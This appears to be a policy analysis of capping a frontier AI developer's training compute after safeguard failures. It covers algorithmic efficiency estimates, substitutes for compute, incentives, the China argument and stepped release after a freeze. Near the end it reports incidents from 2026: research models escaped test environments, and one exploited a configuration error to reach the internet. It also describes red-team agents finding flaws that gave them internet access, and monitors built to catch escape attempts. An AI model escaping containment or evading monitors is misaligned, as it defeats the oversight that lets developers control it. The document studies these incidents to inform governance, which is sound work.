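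In time, "confidential computing" might reduce the conflict. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area that the provider can't inspect, and can certify particular facts about it, such as how much compute a training run used. The customer could then prove those facts without showing its code or data. In 2024, Heim and colleagues considered this promising but not yet proven in commercial use, and work on verifying training runs was less advanced than work on auditing finished models.

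A US government advisory committee on telecommunications criticized the 2024 proposal's plan to verify every foreign customer, however small. According to Heim and colleagues, the committee thought the plan would do little against cyberattacks, intrude on privacy and make American cloud companies less competitive. Limiting checks to customers with tens of thousands of chips would avoid most of these problems, though foreign governments and companies might still prefer a supplier that doesn't report to Washington.

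Google rents chips to Anthropic and also competes with it. If Google could decide when Anthropic had reached its cap, it could slow a rival down and blame the law. It might also learn how much Anthropic was renting elsewhere. Both risks are smaller if the regulator combines the providers' figures and gives each provider only its own limit. For example, a developer with an annual allowance of 100 units could choose to split it 60/40 between two providers, and the regulator would tell each provider its limit without telling it about the other. A provider would be allowed to refuse capacity because of the cap only under a written order, which the developer could challenge.

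The fixed costs of compliance might burden smaller cloud companies more than Amazon or Microsoft. Heim and colleagues expect little effect on competition, because the duties would fall only on providers able to host jobs costing tens of millions of dollars or more. Providers that large can probably afford to report their largest customers' bills to a regulator.

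## How far could a capped developer progress without more training compute?

A developer under a freeze could keep improving its models through better algorithms and data, perhaps at a quarter to a half of its usual pace in the first year. Estimates of this gain are very uncertain, and it may shrink if the developer can't scale up its experiments. Uncapped rivals would benefit from the same improvements while also adding chips, so the frozen developer would fall further behind them.

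### Effective compute

Analysts combine the two sources of progress in a single quantity:

effective compute = physical compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date

Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP this year and the same amount next year, but by then has found methods that need only a third of the compute to reach a given level of capability. Its effective compute next year is 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which means its model should be about as good as one trained with that much compute using this year's methods.

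Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an informal essay, argues that much of what is called algorithmic progress probably comes from better training data. Developers have moved from raw web text to carefully filtered and often machine-written text, aimed at the tasks they want their models to do. A cap on compute would not limit a developer's spending on human experts to write such data.

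### How researchers estimate efficiency

Researchers infer efficiency from the training compute, capability and release date of many models because they can't observe it directly. Developers often keep the amount of compute secret.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a statistical model to language models released from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that better pretraining methods doubled effective compute every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is growth of about 2.7 times a year, which analysts usually round to three. The estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it leaves out fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

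A newer estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined scores on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, to place 179 models on one scale of capability. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is how much additional compute helps and b is the quality of the developer's methods. To separate the two, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. These gave an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

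e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

The plausible range for the yearly gain is from 1 (no gain) to 50. It is wide because k is estimated from only three families of four models each. Llama 2 alone implies a gain of about fourfold a year, and Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold.

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The post tracks the least training compute any model had used to reach each level of capability. Between 2023 and 2025, that minimum fell by a median of 16-fold a year across capability levels, and by a weighted average of about 60-fold a year.

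| Source | What it estimates | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining efficiency, 2012–2023 | About 3× |
| Ho and colleagues | Efficiency of frontier models, without distilled ones | 6× (range 1–50×) |
| Epoch AI | All training, as a personal best guess | 10× (range 2–50×) |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing capability, 2023–2025 | 16–60× |

### Catching up is easier than leading

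MIRI's figures are higher mainly because they measure catch-up progress rather than frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reproduce a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the improvement in the most capable models that comes from better methods. Catching up is easier because developers know that the goal is achievable, may have read how others reached it, and can train on the stronger model's outputs.

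A developer that leads the field when its training compute is frozen can improve only through frontier progress. Once rivals overtake it, it can also improve by catching up to them, so the effect of a cap depends on the rates of both frontier progress and catch-up.

The catch-up rate is also uncertain. The full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates gains from twofold to almost 30,000-fold a year, depending on the level of capability. One commenter called the method unreliable because of this range. They also pointed out that newer models may be better prepared for the benchmarks used, and that many use more computation on each answer, which a count of training compute doesn't include.

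The disagreement was smaller than it first appeared. The post's author settled on a best guess of twentyfold for the coming year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The commenter predicted that the minimum compute for one level of capability would fall about 13-fold.

Other assumptions explain some of the remaining differences. The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI, the economist Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could seriously bias the result and that true growth might be up to nine times slower.

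### What would a freeze leave?

If physical compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. If a freeze stops the growth in physical compute without slowing efficiency gains, effective compute still grows threefold a year. The table shows effective compute as a multiple of its starting level on these assumptions.

| Efficiency gain per year | Frozen developer after one year | Uncapped rival after one year | Frozen developer after two years | Uncapped rival after two years |
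|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3 | 15 | 9 | 225 |
| 6× | 6 | 30 | 36 | 900 |

In both rows, the rival has five times the developer's effective compute after one year and 25 times after two, the same ratios as for physical compute. Efficiency gains that everyone shares improve the frozen developer's models, but they don't reduce the rival's proportional lead in compute.

In absolute terms, the freeze delays a developer's progress. An uncapped developer gets a fivefold increase in effective compute from additional chips every year. A frozen developer would need about 18 months to get the same increase from efficiency alone if efficiency improves 3× a year, and about 11 months if it improves 6× a year.

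Capability seems to rise with the logarithm of effective compute, so the best way to compare the two growth rates is by their logarithms. The freeze leaves 41% of the normal rate of capability progress at 3× (log 3 / log 15) and 53% at 6× (log 6 / log 30).

Ho and colleagues get a similar result. Frontier capability has risen by about 0.55 units a year on their scale, and they estimate that it would rise by about 0.3 a year with training compute held fixed. This estimate uses the same values of k and b as the 53%, so it isn't independent support for that figure. The 0.3 could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, or about a fifth to nine-tenths of the normal rate.

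They also convert capability into the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a person. An increase of 0.55 units multiplies that length by 7.6, and an increase of 0.3 units triples it. If a developer's best model could do two-hour tasks at the start of a freeze, its best model a year later could do six-hour tasks, compared with 15-hour tasks without the freeze.

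The catch-up rate helps estimate how long the frozen developer would take to match a rival's model. Suppose that after one year a rival trains a model with five times the developer's compute. The developer can match it once the compute needed for that capability has fallen fivefold. This takes 18 months at 3× a year, seven months at 16× and five at 60×. If the rival's model comes after two years and uses 25 times the developer's compute, the developer needs about 14 months at 16×.

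A frontier developer may face longer lags than these. Most of MIRI's evidence concerns models well below the frontier. At the three highest capability levels for which MIRI could estimate a trend, the gain was only 2- to 11-fold a year, and each trend was based on just two or three models.

### Efficiency gains may depend on scale

The calculation for a freeze assumes that a better method helps equally at any scale and that developers would keep finding such methods. If some methods help more in larger training runs, part of the measured efficiency gain comes from using more compute, and a freeze would remove that part too.

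Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models and removing or replacing one improvement at a time. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed at small scale by less than a factor of 10. Adding estimates for other improvements brought the total to less than a factor of 100, far below the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study reported for 2012–2023.

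Most of the missing gain seemed to depend on scale. The largest part came from replacing LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token after another, with the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. The researchers estimated that this switch reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 77 at the scale of 2017 training runs and about 350 at the scale of 2023 runs. Another part came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. These two changes account for 88% of the total gain the researchers could explain, measured in logarithms.

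Using only part of a network for each token might make it twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer at every scale. If a developer trained increasingly large versions of this network, their measured efficiency would grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stay at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. The developer would have discovered nothing new after the first version. All the apparent growth would come from using more compute, so it would stop under a freeze.

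The frozen developer would keep the efficiency it had already gained at its present scale, and it could still get a large one-time improvement by inventing or adopting a better design. It would lose the further gains its methods would have brought at larger scales, and it might miss new methods that only work well there. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

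This evidence is suggestive but weak. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, so applying the results to the training runs of 2023 required extrapolating over several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI puts the study's total gain at more than 20,000-fold, while the study's current version gives 3,360-fold at a somewhat smaller scale. The study also included no experiments on training data and does not cover reinforcement learning. Epoch AI points out that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale.

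*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as the developer has enough training compute to exploit them. A freeze would then stop progress once the developer lacked the compute to exploit further improvements. At the other extreme, efficiency gains don't depend on scale, and the 41% and 53% estimates apply. The truth is probably between these extremes.

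### Would a cap slow the search for better methods?

Researchers need compute to test ideas as well as to train finished models. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute was used to develop 36 pretraining improvements that went into two openly published models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. The estimate for each improvement is the total compute used in the original paper's experiments.

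Many of the 36 improvements needed little compute to develop. The experiments that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, and all its models trained on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the improvements needed a negligible number of operations, often because they did the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers could check them without a full training run.

Barnett then asked which improvements researchers could have developed under strict compute limits. About half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train its 2019 model GPT-2. About half would also have been possible on no more than eight Nvidia H100 chips. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

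A freeze on a frontier developer would be far looser than either limit. The compute used to develop new improvements has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett projects that a typical improvement will take around 10^24 FLOP by 2028. A developer with an annual allowance of 5 × 10^26 FLOP could run 500 sets of experiments of that size, but would then have no compute left to train a large model.

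However, Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, which published papers rarely report, and later checks that an improvement still helps in a large model. Some promising ideas stop working at larger scales. A frozen developer could test ideas up to its present scale but couldn't find out whether they work beyond it.

A less optimistic estimate comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, experimental compute is the only input that drives algorithmic progress:

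rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is efficiency, E is the compute used for experiments, β reflects how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ reflects how much it helps to run more experiments. In the long run, efficiency can keep growing at a steady rate only if experimental compute grows. If all research and training compute grows half as fast, so does the length of tasks that models can complete.

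A freeze would therefore end steady growth in efficiency, though not immediately. Suppose that efficiency had been growing threefold a year while experimental compute grew fivefold, and that doubling experiments doubles the speed of progress (λ = 1). If experimental compute then stops growing, the model implies that after t years efficiency will have risen by a factor of

(1 + 1.61t)^0.68.

Effective compute would reach 1.9 times its starting level after one year and 2.7 times after two, compared with three and nine times in the simple arithmetic. Its logarithmic growth rate would be about a quarter of normal in the first year and an eighth in the second.

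Whitfill and colleagues support their model with data from two AI model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the length of tasks that models could complete rose fairly steadily with training compute. The researchers do not consider this evidence decisive, because the data also fit other theories and are not a direct test of whether experiments depend on compute as their model assumes.

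A more important caveat for a cap on one developer is that the model ties efficiency gains to the compute used to find them and leaves out what the developer can learn from others. Uncapped companies and universities would keep publishing research, and employees would keep moving between companies. The capped developer's efficiency might therefore grow almost as fast as its rivals', even if its own researchers had too little compute.

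A cap on all research and training would also force the developer to choose between experiments and a larger model.

### Could AI researchers get around the limit?

AI systems already do some research at AI companies. If they did most of it, a developer could have many more researchers without hiring anyone. It might then improve its methods quickly even with a fixed supply of compute.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* considers a company that could replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which would be equivalent to 900 times as many researcher-hours. Better software would let the company run more AI systems or more capable ones, and these would improve the software further. The paper assumes that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from compute, and states that its analysis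 involves a good deal of guesswork.

How far a capped developer could progress depends partly on whether its researchers can make up for scarce compute. They might do so by choosing experiments more carefully and running smaller ones, or they might have plenty of ideas but too few chips to test them.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily researchers can replace compute, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated this elasticity of substitution by comparing how much research compute and how many employees each company used as the prices of both changed. If the elasticity is above one, additional researchers can replace compute fairly easily. If it is below one, compute becomes a bottleneck, and at zero, additional researchers achieve nothing without more compute.

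Two versions of the model produced opposite results. In the version that counted research compute directly, the elasticity was 2.58, so researchers could easily replace compute. In the version that counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

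The data can't show which version is right, because Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also models research with a fixed stock of physical compute. In its model, better technology makes each unit of compute do more research and reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. But the model doesn't show whether a shortage of compute for training or experiments would stop this process.

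Epoch AI leans toward expecting strong bottlenecks, but gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year. If that happened, a freeze on training compute would hardly restrain a developer.

A cap on all research compute would still have some effect, because AI systems that do research run on chips and would use the same allowance as their experiments. As efficiency improved, the developer could run more of these systems on the same chips, so the cap would become less restrictive over time. A regulator should therefore monitor the share of a capped developer's research that AI systems do, as well as the compute the research uses.

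### More computation on each answer

A developer can also improve results after training by letting a model work longer on each question. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models, which work this way, improved as much on some science and math benchmarks as they would have with ten times the training compute. A cap that excluded the compute used to serve customers would not limit this.

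The benefit requires some training compute, because the reinforcement learning used to train these models would count toward the cap. Frontier developers already have reasoning models, so they have had much of this one-time gain.

Beyond that, each improvement makes answers slower and more expensive. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B is smaller than its predecessor, Qwen2.5-72B, and took about a tenth of the training compute. It scores higher but costs more to use because it writes many more tokens per answer, according to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

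Customers may refuse to pay for answers that cost ten times as much, but cost is less of an obstacle to dangerous uses. The same post cites an experiment in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. A criminal could afford many times that. So even if a frozen model needed long computation to carry out a harmful task, the freeze would offer little protection.

### Learning from stronger models

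Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, can save a lot of compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and needed about 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

A capped developer could distill its own best model into one that takes less compute to run. This would free compute for other research, but the new model normally wouldn't be better than the original. To advance by distillation, the developer would need access to a stronger model, most likely a rival's.

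Rivals can make distillation difficult by forbidding customers to train competing models on their models' outputs, monitoring for suspicious use, and closing accounts. Anthropic reportedly cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude. A developer that had fallen well behind would have more to gain from distillation, and its rivals would have more reason to prevent it.

The developer could also build on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and so benefit from training compute that another company paid for. This benefit may be small for a frontier developer. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a strong open-weight model from September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, less than 1% of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP allowance in the example.

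If the freeze lasted long enough for an open-weight model to overtake the developer's own, the developer could download that model, fine-tune it, and return to near the level of the best open models. The freeze could still keep the developer behind its strongest rivals.

### What GPT-5 shows about fixed compute

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about half a year after GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Yet Ho and colleagues score GPT-5 at 2.65 and GPT-4.5 at 2.09, a difference of about one year's normal progress at the frontier. GPT-5 also did slightly better than Grok 4, which, according to Epoch AI, used around five times as much training compute.

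A freeze on the size of a developer's largest training run would therefore not have prevented GPT-5. A single large advance of this kind could offset a year or more of frozen compute.

The case is much weaker evidence about a freeze on compute for all research and training. GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model, so part of the difference reflects a new technique that OpenAI had to develop in other experiments. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's total compute for research and training was still growing quickly. OpenAI may also have used a larger model to help train a smaller one. Epoch AI sees some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3, an earlier reasoning model, from GPT-4.5. The compute for GPT-5's own training includes none of this work.

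This is another reason to cap a company's total research and training compute instead of its largest run. Under a total cap, the developer could still make a similar advance, but it would have to do so within its compute allowance.

### Adapting to the cap and breaking it

Most of these substitutes would be legal. A growth cap limits compute, so a developer that makes better use of its allowance still complies with the cap, just as Wells Fargo complied with its asset cap when it expanded in businesses that needed few assets. The law should state which responses it allows.

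| Developer's response | Status under a cap on all research and training compute |
|---|---|
| Adopting better algorithms or buying better data | Allowed |
| Letting models work longer on customers' questions | Allowed |
| Fine-tuning another company's open-weight model | Allowed, but the fine-tuning counts |
| Training on a rival's outputs | Allowed by the cap, though perhaps not by the rival's terms; the training counts |
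| Generating training data with its own models | Allowed, but the computation counts |
| Paying a contractor to train a model and not declaring it | Breach |
| Recording research as service to customers | Breach |

Punishing a developer for becoming more efficient would be a mistake, because it would discourage methods that save money and electricity, and the regulator would find it very hard to prove which ideas the developer had used. But if an unsafe developer adapts legally and its models become much more dangerous, the cap has failed even though nobody has broken it. Regulators could respond in three ways.

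#### Counting more compute

A cap on all research and training compute already covers the easiest substitutes. Extending it to the compute used to serve customers would limit how long models could work on each answer, but would badly hurt the developer's business. A narrower rule could limit the compute a model may use on a single task, at least for the risky kinds of task that led to the cap.

Efficiency improvements, such as needing only a third as much compute for the same result, would help a developer just as much under a broad count of compute as under a narrow one.

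#### Tightening the cap every year

A regulator could offset efficiency gains by setting g in the growth-cap formula below one, so that the allowance shrinks each year. If efficiency rises threefold a year, g would have to be one-third to hold effective compute constant. The allowance of the developer in the example would fall from 5 × 10^26 FLOP to 1.7 × 10^26 after one year and 5.6 × 10^25 after two. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, the allowance would have to fall by five-sixths each year.

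This would be much harsher than a freeze, and the regulator wouldn't know how fast to cut. Suppose it cut compute by two-thirds a year. Effective compute would still more than triple each year if efficiency rose tenfold, but it would halve if efficiency rose by only 50%. The published estimates allow for both cases.

If efficiency depends on scale, a two-thirds cut in training compute would more than cancel a threefold efficiency gain, because a developer forced to train smaller models would lose part of the advantage its methods have in large ones. The cuts would also reduce the compute available for repairs, unless the regulator exempted repair work. A modest reduction might be defensible after a very serious failure, but no one can calculate cuts precisely enough to hold effective compute constant.

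#### Limiting measured capability

Regulators could instead limit what the developer's models can do, which is closer to the concern behind the cap. The EU's AI Act offers some precedent. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, the Act lets the Commission treat a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities as well as its training compute, and requires the Commission to keep the criteria up to date.

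A general score like the one from Ho and colleagues would be a poor legal limit. It compresses many abilities into one number, but developers specialize. Claude models, for example, do better on a coding benchmark than their general scores predict, and worse on one that tests understanding of images. A developer could stay below a general limit while greatly improving one dangerous skill. The ten best models also scored within about 0.2 units of each other, so small measurement errors could change which models exceed the limit.

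The score might still serve as a warning. Ho and colleagues tested on simulated data whether their method could detect a sudden doubling in the pace of AI progress. Detection usually took two to three months, but when there was no acceleration, the method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. It would probably do worse for a single developer, which releases only a few models a year. An unexpected jump in the score should therefore lead to an inspection rather than an automatic penalty.

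A limit based on tests of specific dangerous abilities would work better. If a developer's test environments had failed to contain its agents, for example, the regulator could test each new model's hacking skill. If a model scored clearly higher than its predecessor, the developer could not run it with access to outside networks until passing a new containment inspection. The developer could still improve its models in other ways.

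A limit based on capability tests takes effect only after a model has the new ability, though testing copies of the model during training would give earlier warning. The regulator would still need the compute cap, which applies before training begins. The cap would slow the developer's progress, and the tests would show when better methods had made the cap too weak.

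## What would a cap do to the developer, its rivals and the pace of AI?

A freeze would do a developer little harm at first, but the harm would grow each month as its rivals released better models. This would give the developer a stronger reason to repair its safeguards than a fixed fine would. But capping one company would delay the most advanced AI by a few months at most, and customers and researchers might move to competitors that were no safer. The closest evidence is from the training pauses of 2026, which were voluntary and brief.

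### What the developer would lose

The developer could keep selling access to its existing models, so its revenue wouldn't fall immediately. It would lose customers later, when rivals had better models. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months for safety reasons. Amodei said the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, as quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. A year's freeze could erase a leading developer's whole lead.

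The developer would also have to find a use for new chips. Anthropic's roughly $800 billion of computing contracts equal about 45 years of spending at its early-2026 rate, so it expects to grow a great deal. Suppose its total compute doubles every six months from 100 units in early 2026, with 66 going to research and internal use and 34 to customers. If a freeze held research and internal use at 66 units, customers would have to use 134 units after six months and 334 after a year, almost four times and almost ten times their original amount.

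Anthropic says demand exceeds its supply, so it could probably sell the first part of this extra capacity easily. Selling ten times as much within a year would be harder. It could rent out the surplus, but the most likely customers for tens of thousands of AI chips are other AI developers, which could use them for training. If it didn't rent them out, Anthropic would be paying for idle chips.

Researchers would feel the cap sooner than customers would. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of inference a day, at customer prices, to run AI agents. A cap on all research compute would include this use, so as a capped company's researchers used agents more, it would have less compute left for training.

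Some researchers would probably leave for a company where they could train larger models. Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and a public finding of weak safeguards would damage that kind of reputation. But a freeze would also let some staff switch to fixing the safeguards. During its current training delay, Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

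Investors' reaction to a cap is hard to predict. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on November 30, the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it to its global indexes, according to Tech Trenches. A voluntary six-week delay is also very different from a freeze with no end date. In a filing before its stock market listing, Anthropic warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

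### Would the threat of a cap speed up repairs?

Suppose a developer thinks it has a 20% chance of failing its next inspection, and expects the resulting freeze to cost it $1 billion. If $100 million of security work would reduce that chance to 5%, the work would lower the developer's expected loss by $150 million and so pay for itself. If the penalty were instead a fixed fine of $10 million, the same work would lower the expected loss by only $1.5 million, and the developer would do better to risk the fine.

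A freeze also gives a developer a financial reason to make repairs quickly after a failed inspection, which a fixed fine does not. Suppose the repairs would take a year with the usual staff, or six months if the company reassigned 150 engineers at a cost of $500,000 each per year. The faster repair would cost an extra $37.5 million. A developer that had already paid a fixed fine would gain nothing by hurrying. Under a freeze that cost it $1 million a day, finishing six months early would save it about $180 million.

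A large enough daily fine could create the same incentives, but a rich developer could pay it and keep training more dangerous models. The regulator would also have to guess the right amount. A freeze hurts a developer more if it has more to gain from additional compute. But a developer that has just finished a large run and has no plans for another might lose almost nothing for several months.

Anthropic's work in the spring of 2026 gives some idea of how fast a motivated company can move. The company redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its normal work. Most teams had met them by early summer, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). But Anthropic overlooked the environments in which outside companies tested its models, where the breaches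 it disclosed in July happened. A developer eager to escape a cap would likewise concentrate on the tests it had to pass.

### Where customers and researchers would go

Customers who left a capped developer would mostly look for a better or cheaper model. Amodei argues that customers sometimes reward responsible companies, which encourages others to copy them, but he accepts that commercial competition also pushes companies to cut corners. Some of the deposits that left Wells Fargo went to regional banks and may have made them more fragile. Similarly, a capped developer's customers could move to a rival with equally poor safeguards, giving it more money and influence.

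The risk is greatest if the regulator has inspected only one company. If every large developer has taken the same test, customers can at least move to one that passed. Rivals would also gain researchers who know the capped developer's methods, and perhaps its surplus chips. A rival that grew suddenly might outgrow its safeguards. Soon after imposing a cap, the regulator should therefore inspect the companies that gain the most from it.

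Developers worry about falling behind rivals. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said its September pause hurt its competitive position, and that it wants common standards so that companies that take longer over safety don't lose out to faster ones. A cap on one company puts it at the same disadvantage. This seems fair if its safeguards are worse than its rivals', but it is harder to defend if its weaknesses were only the first to be discovered.

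### Would the frontier slow down?

If the capped developer wasn't the leader, the most capable models would keep improving at about the same pace. If it was the leader, progress would stall only until the runner-up caught up. Amodei says US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the leader were three months ahead, freezing it for a year would delay progress by about three months.

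The delay could be a little longer because rivals would have fewer of the leader's new ideas to copy. It could be shorter if the leader's researchers and chips moved to the runner-up, or if the leader's own models kept improving through better methods. Either way, capping one company is a poor way to slow the industry.

### The China argument

The usual objection to slowing American AI is that China would overtake. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. WPXI reports that he puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. The AI Futures Project puts it at 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if US companies halted altogether. It argues that much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, so Chinese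 companies would have less to copy if the US stopped.

That year is a forecasters' judgment and assumes that every US developer stops. If only one company were capped, the others would keep going. Suppose the capped company is three months ahead of the next American developer and eight months ahead of China. The American lead would shrink to five months at worst, and would then depend on the new leader. If the capped company were not the leader, the American lead would hardly change. The China argument is therefore much weaker against a growth cap than against a national pause.

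The concern that a cap would shrink the American lead would regain some force if several developers had failures at once. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American companies, both had containment failures in the summer of 2026, so a rule applied equally could have capped both at once. The regulator might then have to allow both some growth, or accept a smaller lead while they fixed the problems.

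Poor security also weakens the objection. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to keep out foreign governments' hackers, so China could obtain a new model soon after an American company trained it. Slowing down while improving security might therefore leave the United States further ahead in the end. This reasoning applies especially to a developer capped for weak security, because any larger model it trained would be easy to steal.

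A year could be enough to repair one company's security or test environments, but it is probably not enough to make far more powerful AI safe. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland, a member of the AI Futures Project, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead. He favors pausing AI research soon and then trying very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed, he thinks the United States should go as slowly as it could without losing.

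### The jump when a freeze ends

The developer's supply of chips keeps growing during a freeze. The developer in the earlier examples uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP a year for research and training, including one large run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If its available hardware triples during a one-year freeze and the regulator then lifts the cap completely, the developer can use 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP a year. It can then train a model with 9 × 10^26 FLOP in the time its last large run took.

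Methods that help only in larger runs could add to the jump. If they raise efficiency by another 50% at the new scale, the developer's first unrestricted model will have 4.5 times the effective compute of its last restricted one. Inspectors will have tested the repaired safeguards only on the weaker models.

A stepped release would spread the increase over a year. Raising the limits by about 32% each quarter would triple them, since 1.316^4 ≈ 3. The table gives the limits in units of 10^26 FLOP.

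| Quarter after the freeze | Annual rate, cap lifted at once | Annual rate, stepped release | Largest single run, stepped release |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Second | 15 | 8.7 | 5.2 |
| Third | 15 | 11.4 | 6.8 |
| Fourth | 15 | 15 | 9 |

Over the year, the developer could use about 10.4 × 10^26 FLOP under the stepped release, compared with 15 × 10^26 if the cap ended at once. The limit on single runs matters more than the yearly total, because the first large model after the freeze could use only about a third more compute than the last one, so inspectors could check whether the safeguards still worked before the developer went further. The developer could carry unused compute into later quarters, because the limit on single runs would stop it from putting everything into one model.

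Each step should depend on a new test of the safeguards, using the developer's latest model. A developer that failed would stay at its current step until it passed.

The table assumes that the supply of chips stops growing when the freeze ends. If it tripled again during the year of release, the developer would reach the last step with three times as much hardware as the limit allowed, and would face the same jump a year later. Each step would have to raise the limit by 73% to absorb both increases in a year. The regulator could instead extend the release over two or three years, but that would prolong the penalty for a company that had already fixed its problems. Even so, the last jump would come after several successful inspections instead of one.

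The AI Futures Project calls unused compute "dry tinder" and worries about it more under an international agreement, when nobody has reached the new frontier and the end of the deal could set off very rapid progress. When a cap on a single company ends, its rivals are already training larger models, so the main danger is that the company outgrows its safeguards again. Wells Fargo expanded rapidly after its asset cap ended, which shows how quickly a company may grow once it is allowed to.

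### What the 2026 pauses show

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some training in the summer of 2026 and announced another pause later in the year.

| Pause | What stopped | How long | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run of this kind | Two weeks; the largest run until August 28 | Stronger isolation and monitoring, and more evidence of alignment |
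| Anthropic, summer | Reinforcement learning for unreleased models in higher-risk environments | Several weeks; some environments were still paused on August 31 | A new monitor that can detect escape attempts, plus manual review in some cases |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until October 1 | Security tests, fixes, and better monitoring and shutdown systems |
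| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | The company's satisfaction with its security and alignment |

None of these stopped all research. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and work on customer products during its August pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic is also continuing smaller experiments, which Amodei expects to make up for part of the delay, UA.News reports.

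The pauses led to repairs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger barriers between its research systems and the internet, and monitoring that alerts staff to suspicious behavior. Staff are expected to stop the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. Before resuming in October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the internet, and the company then fixed those flaws, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

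But OpenAI's first round of repairs did not prevent another failure. OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28, and about three weeks later a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company had decided for itself when it was ready to resume. An independent inspector might have missed the error too, but would have had less reason to hurry the restart.

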